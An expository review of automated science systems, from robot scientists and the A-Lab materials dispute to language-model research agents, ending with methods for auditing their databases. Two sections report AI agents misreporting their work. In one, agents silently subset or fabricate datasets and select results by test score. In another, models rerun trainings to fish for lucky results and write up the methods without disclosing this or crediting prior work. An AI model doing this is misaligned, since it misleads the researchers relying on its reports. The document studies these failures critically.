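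A change could count as "repeatable" even if it did not go in the direction the paper had reported. In the published table, 35 of the 43 pairs have a clear direction in both the paper and the robot's results. The directions agree for 22 pairs (the 21 above, plus one whose paper used modified cells) and disagree for 13. Random guessing would get at least 22 of 35 directions right about 9% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the extracted claims predicted what the robot would measure.

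Some of the disagreements come from what the extracted statements left out. Both teams found that the drug etoposide lowered expression of the gene *p53* in both cell lines, while the text-mined statement said that it raised it. A person who read the paper found that it concerned a splice variant, a different version of the product that cells make from the same gene, so the teams' result is not a firm refutation.

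Another paper reported that resveratrol can raise or lower expression of the gene *TXNIP*, depending on the dose. The extracted statement had no place for a dose, and the robot used 10 micromolar for every compound.

The robot also measured RNA, while some papers had measured protein. The team assumed that the two rise and fall together, which is not always true. For example, the robot found no significant change in estrogen receptor RNA with the drug fulvestrant, perhaps because the drug mainly works by making cells break down the receptor protein.

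In one case, though, the experiment exposed a curation error. The software recorded that fulvestrant lowers expression of the gene *ERBB3*, but the robot measured an increase, as the original paper had reported. The software had also extracted two claims about silibinin, a plant compound, that human readers could not find in the cited papers. The robot found strong evidence for both, with p-values of about 0.00003 and 0.0001. Roper and colleagues count these as lucky discoveries. The two results also show that a drug–gene pair can pass the test when the cited paper never made the claim. Testing random pairs would show how often this happens.

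### Genesis and its database

Genesis, King's next robot scientist, grows yeast in tiny chemostats, which keep a culture growing steadily by adding fresh medium and removing the old at the same rate. King's group aims to run thousands of cycles of hypothesis and experiment in parallel.

Reder and colleagues designed its database, Genesis-DB, to avoid a problem with the earlier robots, Adam and Eve. Those robots relied on internal copies of outside databases, because even a slight change in a database's structure could break the programs that read it. A copy is stable, but it keeps any errors and gaps the source had when it was copied. Genesis-DB requires every record to use an ontology. By convention, ontology developers mark old terms as obsolete rather than delete them, so existing queries should keep working.

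The Genesis ontology follows the guidelines of OBI, the vocabulary for investigations that Soldatova and Rzhetsky had criticized. It covers yeast strains, temperature, growth medium, acidity and RNA measurements. The team added new terms, such as "cell culturing regime", a set of steady conditions that researchers can reuse across experiments.

The team demonstrated the database with data from a published study. They first loaded only the results from yeast grown at 30 °C, from which one program inferred a network of genes that control each other. Three of the genes code for heat shock proteins, which help cells survive heat, but a second program queried the database and found no experiments at high temperature. The team then wrote a hypothesis and an experimental plan into the database and, instead of running the experiment, added the study's 36 °C results. A person had written both programs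 and started them by hand. The demonstration therefore shows that the database can support a research cycle, but not that Genesis can carry one out alone.

The query could reveal the missing temperatures because every record had a field for temperature. A factor with no field would not have shown up as a gap. Grouping fields together can also hide gaps. The team's chart of conditions put lack of oxygen and added salt on one axis, "chemical stress". A program that chose experiments from this chart alone might count a test with salt as also covering lack of oxygen.

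In 2023 Reder and colleagues considered language models too inaccurate to write queries for a laboratory database, citing a 2022 evaluation. That judgment is out of date because today's models write code far better.

### The A-Lab's new materials

In November 2023, a team from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Google DeepMind reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it tried to make. The paper was first titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. After a correction, the title ends in "inorganic materials".

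Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, chose their targets by starting from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures, and taking entries marked "theoretical". These structures have no match in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a large catalogue of known crystals.

The team then filtered the compounds by calculated energy. A compound is stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy, and the team kept those within 10 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom of this limit. They removed compounds with radioactive, toxic or very rare elements, as well as compositions that appeared in a handbook or in a text-mined collection of syntheses. This left 432 candidates, of which 146 should be stable in air. From these, the team picked the ones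 whose ingredients were easy to get.

Marking a structure as theoretical because the ICSD lacks it is a closed-world assumption. According to the corrected paper, many targets had earlier experimental reports of the same or a closely related composition, but the programs proposing recipes did not have those reports.

Programs trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes for each target. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the product by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter from the regular rows of atoms in a crystal and produce peaks at certain angles. The peaks' positions depend mainly on the spacing of the atoms, and their heights depend on which atoms are where.

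Two programs interpreted the pattern. The first, a neural network, identified the compounds in the powder. It was trained on simulated patterns of known compounds made from the target's elements, plus a pattern calculated for the target itself. The second carried out Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystals until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. According to the paper's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues trained this second program on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, Li₂MnO₃. They evaluated it on three mixtures of two other compounds, which was little preparation for targets that together contained 33 elements.

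If the target made up more than half of the product, the A-Lab counted a success and stopped. Otherwise, another program planned new recipes.

### Why the catalogue could not represent disorder

In many crystals, atoms of different elements share the same set of positions at random. This is called compositional disorder. The positions themselves form a regular pattern, but which element occupies each one does not. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, for example, have the same structure and can mix in any proportion. With three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom, the metals could be arranged in either of these ways:

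    ordered:     site_1 = Ni, site_2 = Mg, site_3 = Mg, site_4 = Mg
    disordered:  each site = 75% Mg, 25% Ni

The first line repeats exactly throughout the ordered crystal. In the disordered crystal, each site still holds a whole atom, and the percentages give the chance of finding each element there.

The Materials Project's calculations need a definite atom at every position, so the database can hold ordered structures but not disordered ones. A disordered compound may have been known for decades, but an ordered version with the same composition can still appear in the database as a separate, "theoretical" material.

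Heat makes this worse, because it favors random arrangements. For ideal random mixing in these proportions, the energy advantage of disorder at 1,000 °C is:

    −kT × (0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) ≈ 62 meV per metal atom

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Half the atoms are oxygen, so the advantage is about 31 meV per atom, three times the margin the team allowed when choosing targets. The catalogue's energies are for absolute zero, where this advantage disappears. An ordered compound can therefore look stable in the database even if the furnace produces the disordered version.

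### The critique

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They examined 43 claimed products: the original 41 and two more that people had obtained by changing the heating or regrinding the powder. In seven of the 43, the target made up less than half of the product. They counted the problems in the other 36:

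| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| Very poor fit to the X-ray pattern | 18 |
| The fit used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| The compound had already been reported | 3 |

Some compounds had several of these problems. Only one, CaFe₂P₂O₉, had none.

The magnesium–nickel oxide Mg₃NiO₄ shows how they argued. If its metals were ordered as predicted, the X-ray pattern should have an extra peak near 21.1°, but the peak is missing. The size of the crystal's repeating unit also fits the disordered mixture. It is 4.214 ångströms for magnesium oxide, 4.1718 for nickel oxide and 4.2031 for the A-Lab's product. In mixtures like this, the size changes roughly in proportion to the composition:

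    nickel share = (4.214 − 4.2031) / (4.214 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26

This is close to the intended quarter. The product seems to have had the right composition but not the predicted arrangement. Chemists had studied such mixtures for years.

In other cases, the X-ray data couldn't show whether the material was ordered or disordered. One target contained lead, tin and antimony. Tin and antimony have almost the same number of electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the ordered and disordered versions have nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues could explain the data with tin oxide and a known disordered compound related to the pigment Naples yellow. For another target, MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the main peak that would show order is at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans began at 10°.

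The critics accepted that the A-Lab had probably made three of the predicted compounds, or 5% of the 58 targets. Other laboratories had already reported all three between 2021 and 2023. Those reports give the predictions some support, since DeepMind's related database used a 2021 copy of the ICSD.

Leeman and colleagues did not have the original measurements, so they reconstructed them from published graphs. They did not refit every pattern, and they say their own fits could be improved. These limits matter little when a strong predicted peak is absent, but more when their argument depends on small differences in peak height. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who did not work on either paper, told Chemistry World (2024) that the A-Lab had made several variants of the same compound and taken their different compositions as a sign of new materials. She still called the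 approach worthy of high-level publication.

### The reply and the correction

Chemistry World reports that Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, responded on LinkedIn in December 2023 with further data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He agreed that a person could analyze the X-ray patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

The team published a formal correction in 2026. Szymanski and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, write that "novel" was meant to indicate materials new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also reanalyzed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked this work. The numbers changed as follows:

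| | Original paper | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |

The team removed one target, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because they had included it in the training data by mistake. The critics had traced a disordered version of it to a 1970 paper. A short summary in the PubMed Central copy of the corrected paper still gives the old figures of 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

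The 36 successes in the corrected paper are not the same 36 compounds that the critics counted. The two groups also define success differently. The A-Lab team counts a product as a success if it is an ordered or partially disordered version of the target. Leeman and colleagues reject this because order can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. In their view, if a predicted material is new only in its order, a disordered product is not that material.

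Much of the dispute therefore depends on what the word "target" means. The correction supports the claim that the A-Lab made compounds with the intended composition and basic structure in most cases. It does not show that they had the predicted order, and it drops the claim that they were new to science. The two sides still disagree on some facts. The team says its 36 patterns fit well only if the target is included, while the critics found known compounds that could explain nearly all the patterns they examined.

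### Which mistakes did the experiments correct?

The A-Lab's experiments did expose some false predictions. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead. LaMnO₃ is a well-known compound, but the calculations had rated it highly unstable, at 120 meV per atom above the limit for stability. The failed syntheses led the team to find this error in the calculated energies.

The experiments also improved some recipes. The first attempts at CaFe₂P₂O₉ at 800 °C stopped at two intermediate compounds that had little tendency to react further. The planning program tried other ingredients, found a route through a different intermediate and reached a yield of 75%. CaFe₂P₂O₉ is the only compound the critics did not fault.

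The programs could learn from these results because they could record them, either as a different known compound or as a low yield. When a disordered product resembled the target, they recorded a success and stopped searching. More experiments interpreted in the same way would only have added more successes of that kind.

What would have revealed the problem differs from case to case:

| Case | What the test missed | What could reveal it |
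|---|---|---|
| Mg₃NiO₄ | The metals were disordered | Comparing the same X-ray pattern with a disordered model |
| MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ | Whether the metals were ordered | Starting the scan below 9.3° |
| The lead, tin and antimony oxide | Whether tin and antimony were ordered | A technique that can tell the two elements apart |
| Etoposide and *p53* | The paper was about a splice variant | Reading the paper, then testing that variant |

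When attempts to make CaCr₂P₂O₉ kept failing, the A-Lab team suspected that a phosphate ingredient was evaporating. They used a second instrument to measure which elements remained in the product and found 0.37 phosphorus atoms for each metal atom, compared with 0.66 in the starting mixture. An X-ray pattern identifies the crystals left in the crucible but does not directly measure what has evaporated.

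## Do systems built on machine learning and language models avoid these limits?

Adam could not state that *BCY1* controls an enzyme, and the A-Lab's programs counted a disordered crystal as a success if it resembled the target. A language model can describe either situation in plain English. Its hypotheses don't have to fit a fixed list of predicates, and it can read a paper's methods section for the dose, strain or oxygen supply that a database record leaves out. It can also propose a concept that no ontology contains, as the language models in ADVENT did when they gave Aleph a predicate for repeated card ranks.

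These are good reasons to expect newer systems to avoid some of the older limits. But a system that can state a hypothesis won't necessarily evaluate it, and details from a paper can still be lost before the system reaches a conclusion. Many machine-learning models are also trained on the same curated databases that earlier systems used.

### Enzyme functions predicted from sequences

DeepECtransformer is a neural network that predicts an enzyme's EC number from its protein sequence. In 2023, *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* reported predictions for 464 unannotated genes of the bacterium *E. coli*. Laboratory tests found the predicted activity in all three proteins chosen for validation. This looked like a major advance because about a quarter of *E. coli*'s proteins still have no precisely known function.

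de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, checked 453 of the predictions by hand. They compared each one with the literature and with several databases, including UniProt, the most widely used database of protein functions:

| Verdict | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already gave the function | 136 | 30% |
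| Correct, but less precise than UniProt | 27 | 6% |
| Correct, and missing from UniProt | 3 | 0.7% |
| Uncertain | 42 | 9% |
| Wrong: the model repeated one EC number across many proteins | 126 | 28% |
| Wrong: the model gave the function of a paralog | 42 | 9% |
| Wrong: other evidence contradicts the function | 77 | 17% |

Only three predictions were both correct and new to UniProt. For 121 proteins, UniProt listed the predicted EC number by August 2024, but 87% of those labels (about 105) were already in the version that supplied the training data, so the model's training data probably included them.

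Among the repeated labels, the model identified 12 proteins as histidine kinases, enzymes that bacteria often use to sense their surroundings. None of the 12 resembles a known histidine kinase, and experiments had already shown that eight of them do something else. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that when a model can't extract useful information from a sequence, it defaults to labels that are common in its training data. If so, uneven coverage can cause wrong predictions even when every training label is correct.

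Other errors conflicted with what biologists know about the cell as a whole. DeepECtransformer labeled the protein YjhQ as an enzyme that makes mycothiol, but *E. coli* doesn't produce mycothiol and lacks the other enzymes of the pathway. A metabolic model like Adam's could have flagged this prediction, because the enzyme's starting material would never appear in the cell. DeepECtransformer processes one sequence at a time and has no model of pathways.

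It also has a narrow hypothesis space, since an EC number can only describe a reaction. It labeled PerR, a protein that controls the activity of genes, as an enzyme that modifies RNA. Adam made a similar mistake with *BCY1*, and in both cases the system had no label for a regulator.

The three laboratory tests were less conclusive than they first seemed. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues accept the prediction for YgfF but consider the one for YjdM uncertain. They reject the one for YciO, which the model had predicted to do the same job as a related enzyme, TsaC. In a test tube, YciO did make TsaC's product, but 20,000 times more slowly than TsaC did under similar conditions (0.14 nanomolar per minute, compared with 2,800). Experiments also show that YciO doesn't do TsaC's job in living cells.

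Some of the 245 predictions marked wrong might still be right. The reviewers often marked a prediction wrong because another gene already supplies the activity and bacteria without that gene lose it. That loss shows that no second enzyme did the same job in that experiment, but one might under other conditions. A few such cases would hardly change the overall result.

The original paper had found that the network relies on functional motifs, short stretches of sequence that matter for an enzyme's activity. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues estimated how much each amino acid contributed to the predictions and found this reliance on motifs only in the correct ones. In the wrong predictions, no part of the sequence stood out, so they were apparently based on something other than the protein's active site.

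### How Kosmos passes findings between agents

A system that reads papers could have looked up whether *E. coli* makes mycothiol. Kosmos, built by the company Edison Scientific, reads papers and also analyzes data. As Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Kosmos*, a scientist gives the system a dataset and a broad objective. In each cycle, it runs up to ten tasks, in which agents analyze the data or search the literature. It adds summaries of the results to a shared store, called a structured world model, and queries the store to choose the next tasks. At the end, it writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or the code for an analysis.

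The world model lets Kosmos work on a much larger scale than earlier agents, which lost track of their task after fewer steps. In an average run, Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. But it now depends on summaries as Adam depended on curated records. If an agent reads that a yeast strain needs lysine only in air but summarizes this as "needs lysine", the next cycle starts from the broader claim. A person can find the missing condition by following the citation, but nothing in the summary indicates that a condition is missing.

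Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three reports. They didn't see the code or papers behind the statements, and had to reproduce each result or find support for it themselves. Mitchener and colleagues give percentages, from which the counts follow:

| Basis of the statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Literature | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |
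| All | 81 of 102 (79.4%) |

The synthesis statements, which interpret the evidence, were the least accurate. Their true accuracy is very uncertain because there were only 19 of them, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues also chose the three reports, which they describe as representative. The scientists counted a literature statement as accurate if they found published support for it, so a false published claim that Kosmos reported faithfully could be counted as accurate.

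In one case study, Kosmos did an analysis well but concluded too much from it. It received measurements of small molecules in the brains of mice, including some mice that researchers had cooled in a way that protects the brain from injury. Kosmos found that cooling mainly changed the molecules that cells use to build DNA and RNA. Its estimates for the 15 most affected molecules almost exactly matched those in the researchers' then-unpublished study. But Kosmos also ruled out that the cells were making more of these molecules from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the dataset couldn't settle this, because it recorded only the amounts present at one time, not how fast each pathway was running.

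Kosmos could describe a pathway's speed perfectly well in words. It went wrong because it drew a conclusion about something nobody had measured.

### Generating theories from a template

Theorizer is a system that generates theories from published papers. Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, used it to produce 2,856 theories from 13,744 papers, mainly about artificial intelligence. It works in four steps:

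1. A user asks for a theory on some subject, and Theorizer finds up to 100 relevant papers.
2. A language model writes an extraction schema for the question, which is a form listing the facts to collect.
3. A cheaper model fills in the form for each paper.
4. A language model reads the completed forms and proposes theories, then revises them.

Every theory consists of laws, each with a scope and a list of evidence. The scope gives the conditions under which the law should hold and any known exceptions. This improves on the statements that Eve tested, which could not specify a drug's dose.

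But a condition can reach the scope only if the form has a field for it or the language model has already learned about it. For a question about giving language models an external memory, the form might cover the type of task, the kind of memory, and the performance with and without it. If memory helps only when the text is very long, but the form has no field for text length, the papers will seem to disagree for no reason, and Theorizer may propose a law about the type of task instead. Unlike Adam's vocabulary, the form changes with each question, so another question might add the missing field. But within one run, the same form applies to every paper.

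Jansen and colleagues tested the theories on later research. Theorizer used papers published up to June 2025, and a language model then looked for papers from the following six months that supported or contradicted each law's predictions. The team compared Theorizer with a language model working from memory alone. Each method ran once with instructions to be accurate and once with instructions to be novel:

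| | Accurate, from memory | Accurate, with papers | Novel, from memory | Novel, with papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws that a later paper tested | 45% | 51% | 4% | 16% |
| Evidence that supported the predictions | 88% | 90% | 34% | 61% |
| Model's own estimate that the law is true | 79% | 83% | 67% | 76% |

Reading papers made little difference to the safer laws but a large one to the novel laws. The model's own confidence estimates were about right for the safer laws but much too high for the novel ones, where a user would most need them to be reliable.

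Later papers tested only 34 of the novel laws generated from memory and 121 of those based on papers. The support rates for the other novel laws could be higher or lower. The 90% figure may also be too high because, as Jansen and colleagues note, researchers often don't publish negative results. Suppose 20 laboratories test a prediction, and it succeeds in ten and fails in ten. If nine of the successes are published but only three of the failures are, the support rate will be 9/12, or 75%, when it should be 50%.

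### Hypotheses as missing links

Other systems combine a language model with a knowledge graph. *HyGRAIL* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looks for hypotheses in MatKG, a materials science graph that software extracted from the literature. It treats a hypothesis as a missing link between two items already in the graph, such as a chemical and a possible application. It can propose seven types of link.

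HyGRAIL first scores each candidate link with a neural network. It accepts the links with the highest scores, rejects those with the lowest and sends the unclear cases to a language model. For each unclear case, HyGRAIL turns nearby links and short paths between the two items into English sentences, which the language model uses to classify the link as plausible or not.

The sentences can't restore what the graph left out. A link in MatKG has a type and a count of the papers it came from, but it has no direction and doesn't record the temperature, the purity of the sample or whether the result was good or bad. Depending on how the software extracted it, a paper reporting that a chemical fails in batteries could add to the same count as one reporting that it works. The language model may supply some of the missing details from its training, but then the conclusion no longer comes from the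 recorded evidence.

Researchers who work with such graphs have noticed the problem. For *HypoChainer*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) interviewed four specialists in cancer and drug research. One pointed to two genes that a graph labeled as involved in cell differentiation and said their actual roles were probably quite different. The missing detail made this specialist trust the graph's explanations less. One remedy is to attach text to the links. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes a research system whose graph of the scientific literature stores the passage in which one paper cites another. The graph still has only four main kinds of item (papers, authors, concepts and resources such as datasets), so individual experiments and negative results have no entries of their own.

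On a sample of 3,000 items from MatKG, HyGRAIL reached an F1 score of 0.429, compared with 0.187 for the best earlier method. Sun and colleagues hid some real links for the system to find and treated pairs with no recorded link as false (the closed-world assumption). They acknowledge that some of these pairs may be real associations that nobody has reported. A language model may also have been trained on the papers behind the hidden links, in which case it could recall an answer without inferring it.

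The test also made good hypotheses far more common than they would be in practice. It had 20 false candidates for every true one, but in the full graph only about one in 1,800 possible pairs of a chemical and an application is linked. Suppose a system finds 43% of the true links and 43% of its proposals are right, for an F1 score of 0.43. With 1,000 true links and 20,000 false candidates, it would make 430 correct proposals and 570 wrong ones. At the density of the full graph, the same 1,000 true links would come with about 1.8 million false candidates. If the system accepted false candidates at the same rate, it would still make 430 correct proposals but also about 51,000 wrong ones, so fewer than 1% of its proposals would be right.

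### Agents that choose their own benchmarks

Research agents can now make choices that people used to make, including which data to test an idea on. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines how two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, make these choices. Both systems plan machine-learning experiments, run them and write papers about the results.

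Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the systems couldn't have seen the data in training. A program had to learn a hidden rule about rows of colored shapes, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red". They made 20 benchmarks, or test datasets, of increasing difficulty and gave them random names. For every run, they shuffled the list and asked the system to pick four. In one condition, the list also showed the best earlier score on each benchmark, which was higher for the easier ones.

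The AI Scientist v2 produced 1,000 research plans in each condition. About a third of the plans named the benchmarks they would use. The table shows how difficult those benchmarks were:

| Earlier scores | Easy | Moderate | Standard | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 18.0% | 17.9% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 23.3% |
| Shown | 47.1% | 16.4% | 11.5% | 9.0% | 15.9% |

An even choice would give 20% at each level. The system came close to that with the scores hidden, but strongly favored the easy benchmarks with the scores shown. Since nothing else about the benchmarks changed, this is good evidence that the scores caused the preference. It doesn't prove that the system chose easy benchmarks to make its results look better. A high earlier score leaves less room for improvement, so an easy benchmark helps a paper that reports a high score more than one that claims a large advance.

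Agent Laboratory, by contrast, took the first four benchmarks on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a selection. A random choice would do this about once in 4,845 runs. Hiding the scores lowered the rate only slightly, to 79.6%. This bias gives whoever orders the list a lot of influence over the results, although it doesn't favor easy data.

Luo and colleagues also gave the systems data with deliberate errors. When they flipped 30% of the labels in the test data, even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should have scored about 70%. Agent Laboratory reported 71% in one run. It had used only part of the dataset, though it hadn't trained on the test data. In another run, it made up a new dataset to save time. The papers it wrote about these two runs didn't mention the changes. The AI Scientist v2 did similar things in five runs, and its papers didn't always say so.

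In the last experiment, Luo and colleagues tested how each system decides which of its results to report. They took five research attempts and swapped their test scores so that the attempt with the best training results had the worst test score. Both systems tended to favor attempts with high test scores, even when the training or validation results were weak. Choosing a method this way makes its reported score too high, because the test data no longer provide an independent check.

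The team found no sign that either system deliberately reported only the more flattering measure of success. The experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models may choose better. But someone reading only the finished papers would not have known about the missing data or discarded attempts.

### Does automation amplify publication bias?

A system that reads every published paper still can't read the experiments that nobody published. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that AI research systems will make this problem worse. The argument starts from what Chauhan calls the null result gap:

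    gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful
          − share that are true or replicate

In psychology, a large project replicated about 36% of 100 studies. If papers present 92% of their hypotheses as successful, the gap between reported and replicated success is 0.92 − 0.36, or 0.56. Chauhan roughly estimates the gap at 0.60 in drug discovery and 0.35 in cancer biology.

An automated system could then widen the gap in three ways. A search for a hypothesis tends to return papers that support it. The language model may turn mixed findings into a confident summary, and an automated reviewer may prefer confident claims when it decides which ideas to keep. Chauhan gives each stage a multiplier and combines them into an amplification index:

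    1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

With lower multipliers of 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1, the index is about 1.52. With 1.1 at every stage, it is 1.33. Chauhan states that the multipliers are first-order estimates, not measurements of a working system. The evidence behind each part varies:

| Part of the argument | Basis |
|---|---|
| 36% of psychology studies replicated | Measured |
| 92% of hypotheses presented as successful | An assumption in the example |
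| Retrieval, 1.4 | Estimated from studies of which results researchers publish and mention in abstracts |
| Generation, 1.3 | Estimated from a study in which language models overgeneralized in 26–73% of summaries |
| Evaluation, 1.2 | Estimated from language models' preference for longer answers and for answers in a certain position |

Two of these estimates don't fit the argument very well. Researchers' tendency to publish strong results already helps create the gap, so using it again to justify the retrieval multiplier risks counting it twice. A reviewer that prefers the first answer it reads will favor positive findings only if they come first.

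The lower settings don't fully answer these objections. Chauhan defines every multiplier as at least 1, so the index can never show that a system reduces the bias, for example by searching specifically for failed replications. The argument gives a plausible reason to worry about what automated systems read, but no evidence yet that the bias doubles. Researchers could measure the effect by giving a system a collection of papers with a known share of negative results and recording how that share changes at each stage.

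### Write-ups that overstate results

The research group Epoch AI tested whether newer models could make a real discovery in machine learning. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way to train language models. Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a method that people had recently published and neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

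On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains from repeated runs, Epoch put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes it more likely that one run will score well by luck. If a method has no effect and its score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the true average. The transcripts show that both models recognized that repeating runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

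The write-ups also made the methods sound more original than they were. They described the new mechanisms in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had drawn on. Owen and Bye say the write-ups misled by leaving things out, not by saying anything directly untrue.

Epoch then tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on part of SDPO. It had searched the provided code for "SDPO", but its write-up didn't mention SDPO or attribute the method to earlier work, so a reader would have mistaken a partly remembered method for a discovery.

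This result shows that the problem persists in much more capable models than those Luo and colleagues tested. It comes from one task with a few models, so it doesn't establish how often such write-ups mislead.

### Which limits are relaxed, and which are harder to see?

Language models have relaxed the limits on what a system can state. A language model could propose that *BCY1* controls a protein kinase, or that a gene matters only when yeast grows in air. Systems that rely on a fixed set of labels, such as DeepECtransformer and HyGRAIL, still have much the same limits as Adam. No system, including a language model, can recover an observation that nobody recorded.

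The limits that remain are harder to find. Anyone can read Adam's list of 20 hypotheses, see that *ARO9* isn't on it and trace the omission to the sequence search. No list shows which hypotheses a language model could have proposed. If it doesn't propose *ARO9*, the reason could be a paper it never found, a detail missing from a summary or something it learned in training.

Jansen and colleagues asked a language model the same question repeatedly. Working from memory, the model soon produced almost nothing but duplicates, while access to papers led to more variety. So a model that can in principle state any theory may keep returning to a few, and a user who asks only once won't notice.

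Provenance also becomes less complete. Kosmos can cite the paper or analysis behind each statement in its reports, which is more than many curated databases offer. But these citations don't cover what the model learned in training, and that knowledge may have determined which hypothesis it considered first.

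## What should people overseeing AI science check?

People can inspect most of the path from an experiment to a machine's conclusion, although nobody can list everything a language model learned in training. It makes sense to check the database first, then individual records, the formal language, the treatment of missing data and the rule that produced the conclusion. People can also test the conclusion by rerunning the system or measuring the same thing in another way.

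### The database snapshot and the inclusion rule

The auditor first needs the exact version of every database the system used and the rule for selecting records. With these, someone else can rebuild the input and see which records the rule excluded.

A single record can greatly change a value used in a model. In *Is systems pharmacology ready to impact upon therapy development?*, Benson, Watterson and colleagues (2017) modeled part of the pathway that makes cholesterol to look for useful drug combinations. For HMGCR, the enzyme that statins block, they averaged 11 published values of a constant that describes how the enzyme responds to its starting material, and got 0.077 millimolar. One of those values is 0.6, and it has no PubMed number in the published table. Without it, the average would be 0.024.

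A rule can also hide data by accident. *Merging and scoring molecular interactions utilising existing community standards* (Villaveces, Jiménez and colleagues, 2015) describes merging four databases of protein interactions. One of them, BioGRID, appeared to have nothing in common with the other three because it used a different numbering system for proteins, so the program could not match them.

This check catches outdated copies and faulty filters but can't show whether the included records are correct. It takes a few hours if the developers saved their input. If they didn't, and the database has changed since, the check may be impossible.

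### A random sample of records

Next, the auditor takes a random sample of the records the system used and compares each one with the publication it cites. The auditor has to decide beforehand what counts as an error, because two teams that checked the same 100 yeast interactions reported error rates of 35% and 4%.

If a fraction *p* of the records is wrong, the chance that *n* random records include no error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an error rate of 2% and 149 records:

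    0.98^149 ≈ 0.049

If 2% or more of the records were wrong, fewer than 5% of random samples of 149 records would contain no errors. Finding no errors in 149 randomly chosen records therefore supports, at 95% confidence, an error rate below 2%. Supporting a rate below 1% takes 299 records without an error, and a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995.

Good databases will often fail this test. Keseler and colleagues found an error rate of 1.58% in two carefully curated databases, and at that rate only about 9% of 149-record samples would contain no errors. If the auditor finds one error in 149 records, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 2% to about 3.1%. An auditor who wants to allow for one error and still support a rate below 2% should decide before starting to check 236 records.

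The calculation assumes that the checker notices every error. If the checker misses a quarter of them, finding no errors in 149 records supports only the conclusion that the error rate is below about 2.7%. Checking 149 records at 15 minutes each would take about 37 hours.

Auditing a sample of database records can't measure omissions, because the auditor can only draw records that exist. Suppose a set of papers reports 20,000 findings and curators enter 10,000 of them without a mistake. Every sample will be free of errors, even though half the findings are missing. To measure omissions, the auditor has to choose papers at random, list their findings without looking at the database, and then look each one up. This method still can't detect unpublished experiments.

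A random sample can also miss a group of related errors. *Exploring inconsistencies in genome-wide protein function annotations* (Andorf, Dobbs and Honavar, 2007) compared two sources of labels for which amino acids each of 211 mouse protein kinases attaches phosphate to. The sources disagreed on 201 of the kinases. All 211 had an annotation from the same project, with an evidence code for computer predictions that a curator had reviewed. If a database of 100,000 records contained 201 bad ones, a random sample of 149 would miss all of them about 74% of the time. A small separate sample for each evidence code would almost certainly find such a group.

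Comparing databases takes little work, but a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. Andorf and colleagues trained a program on human kinases to predict the labels from protein sequences, then tested it on mouse kinases. Its predictions matched the mouse labels 97.1% of the time when the labels came from UniProt, but only 4.2% of the time when they came from Gene Ontology and included the project's annotations. Human and mouse kinases are very similar, so this is good evidence that the project's labels were wrong. The Gene Ontology labels for 136 rat proteins had also come from the doubtful mouse records. The project's team published a response alongside the paper.

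### What the formal language can't express

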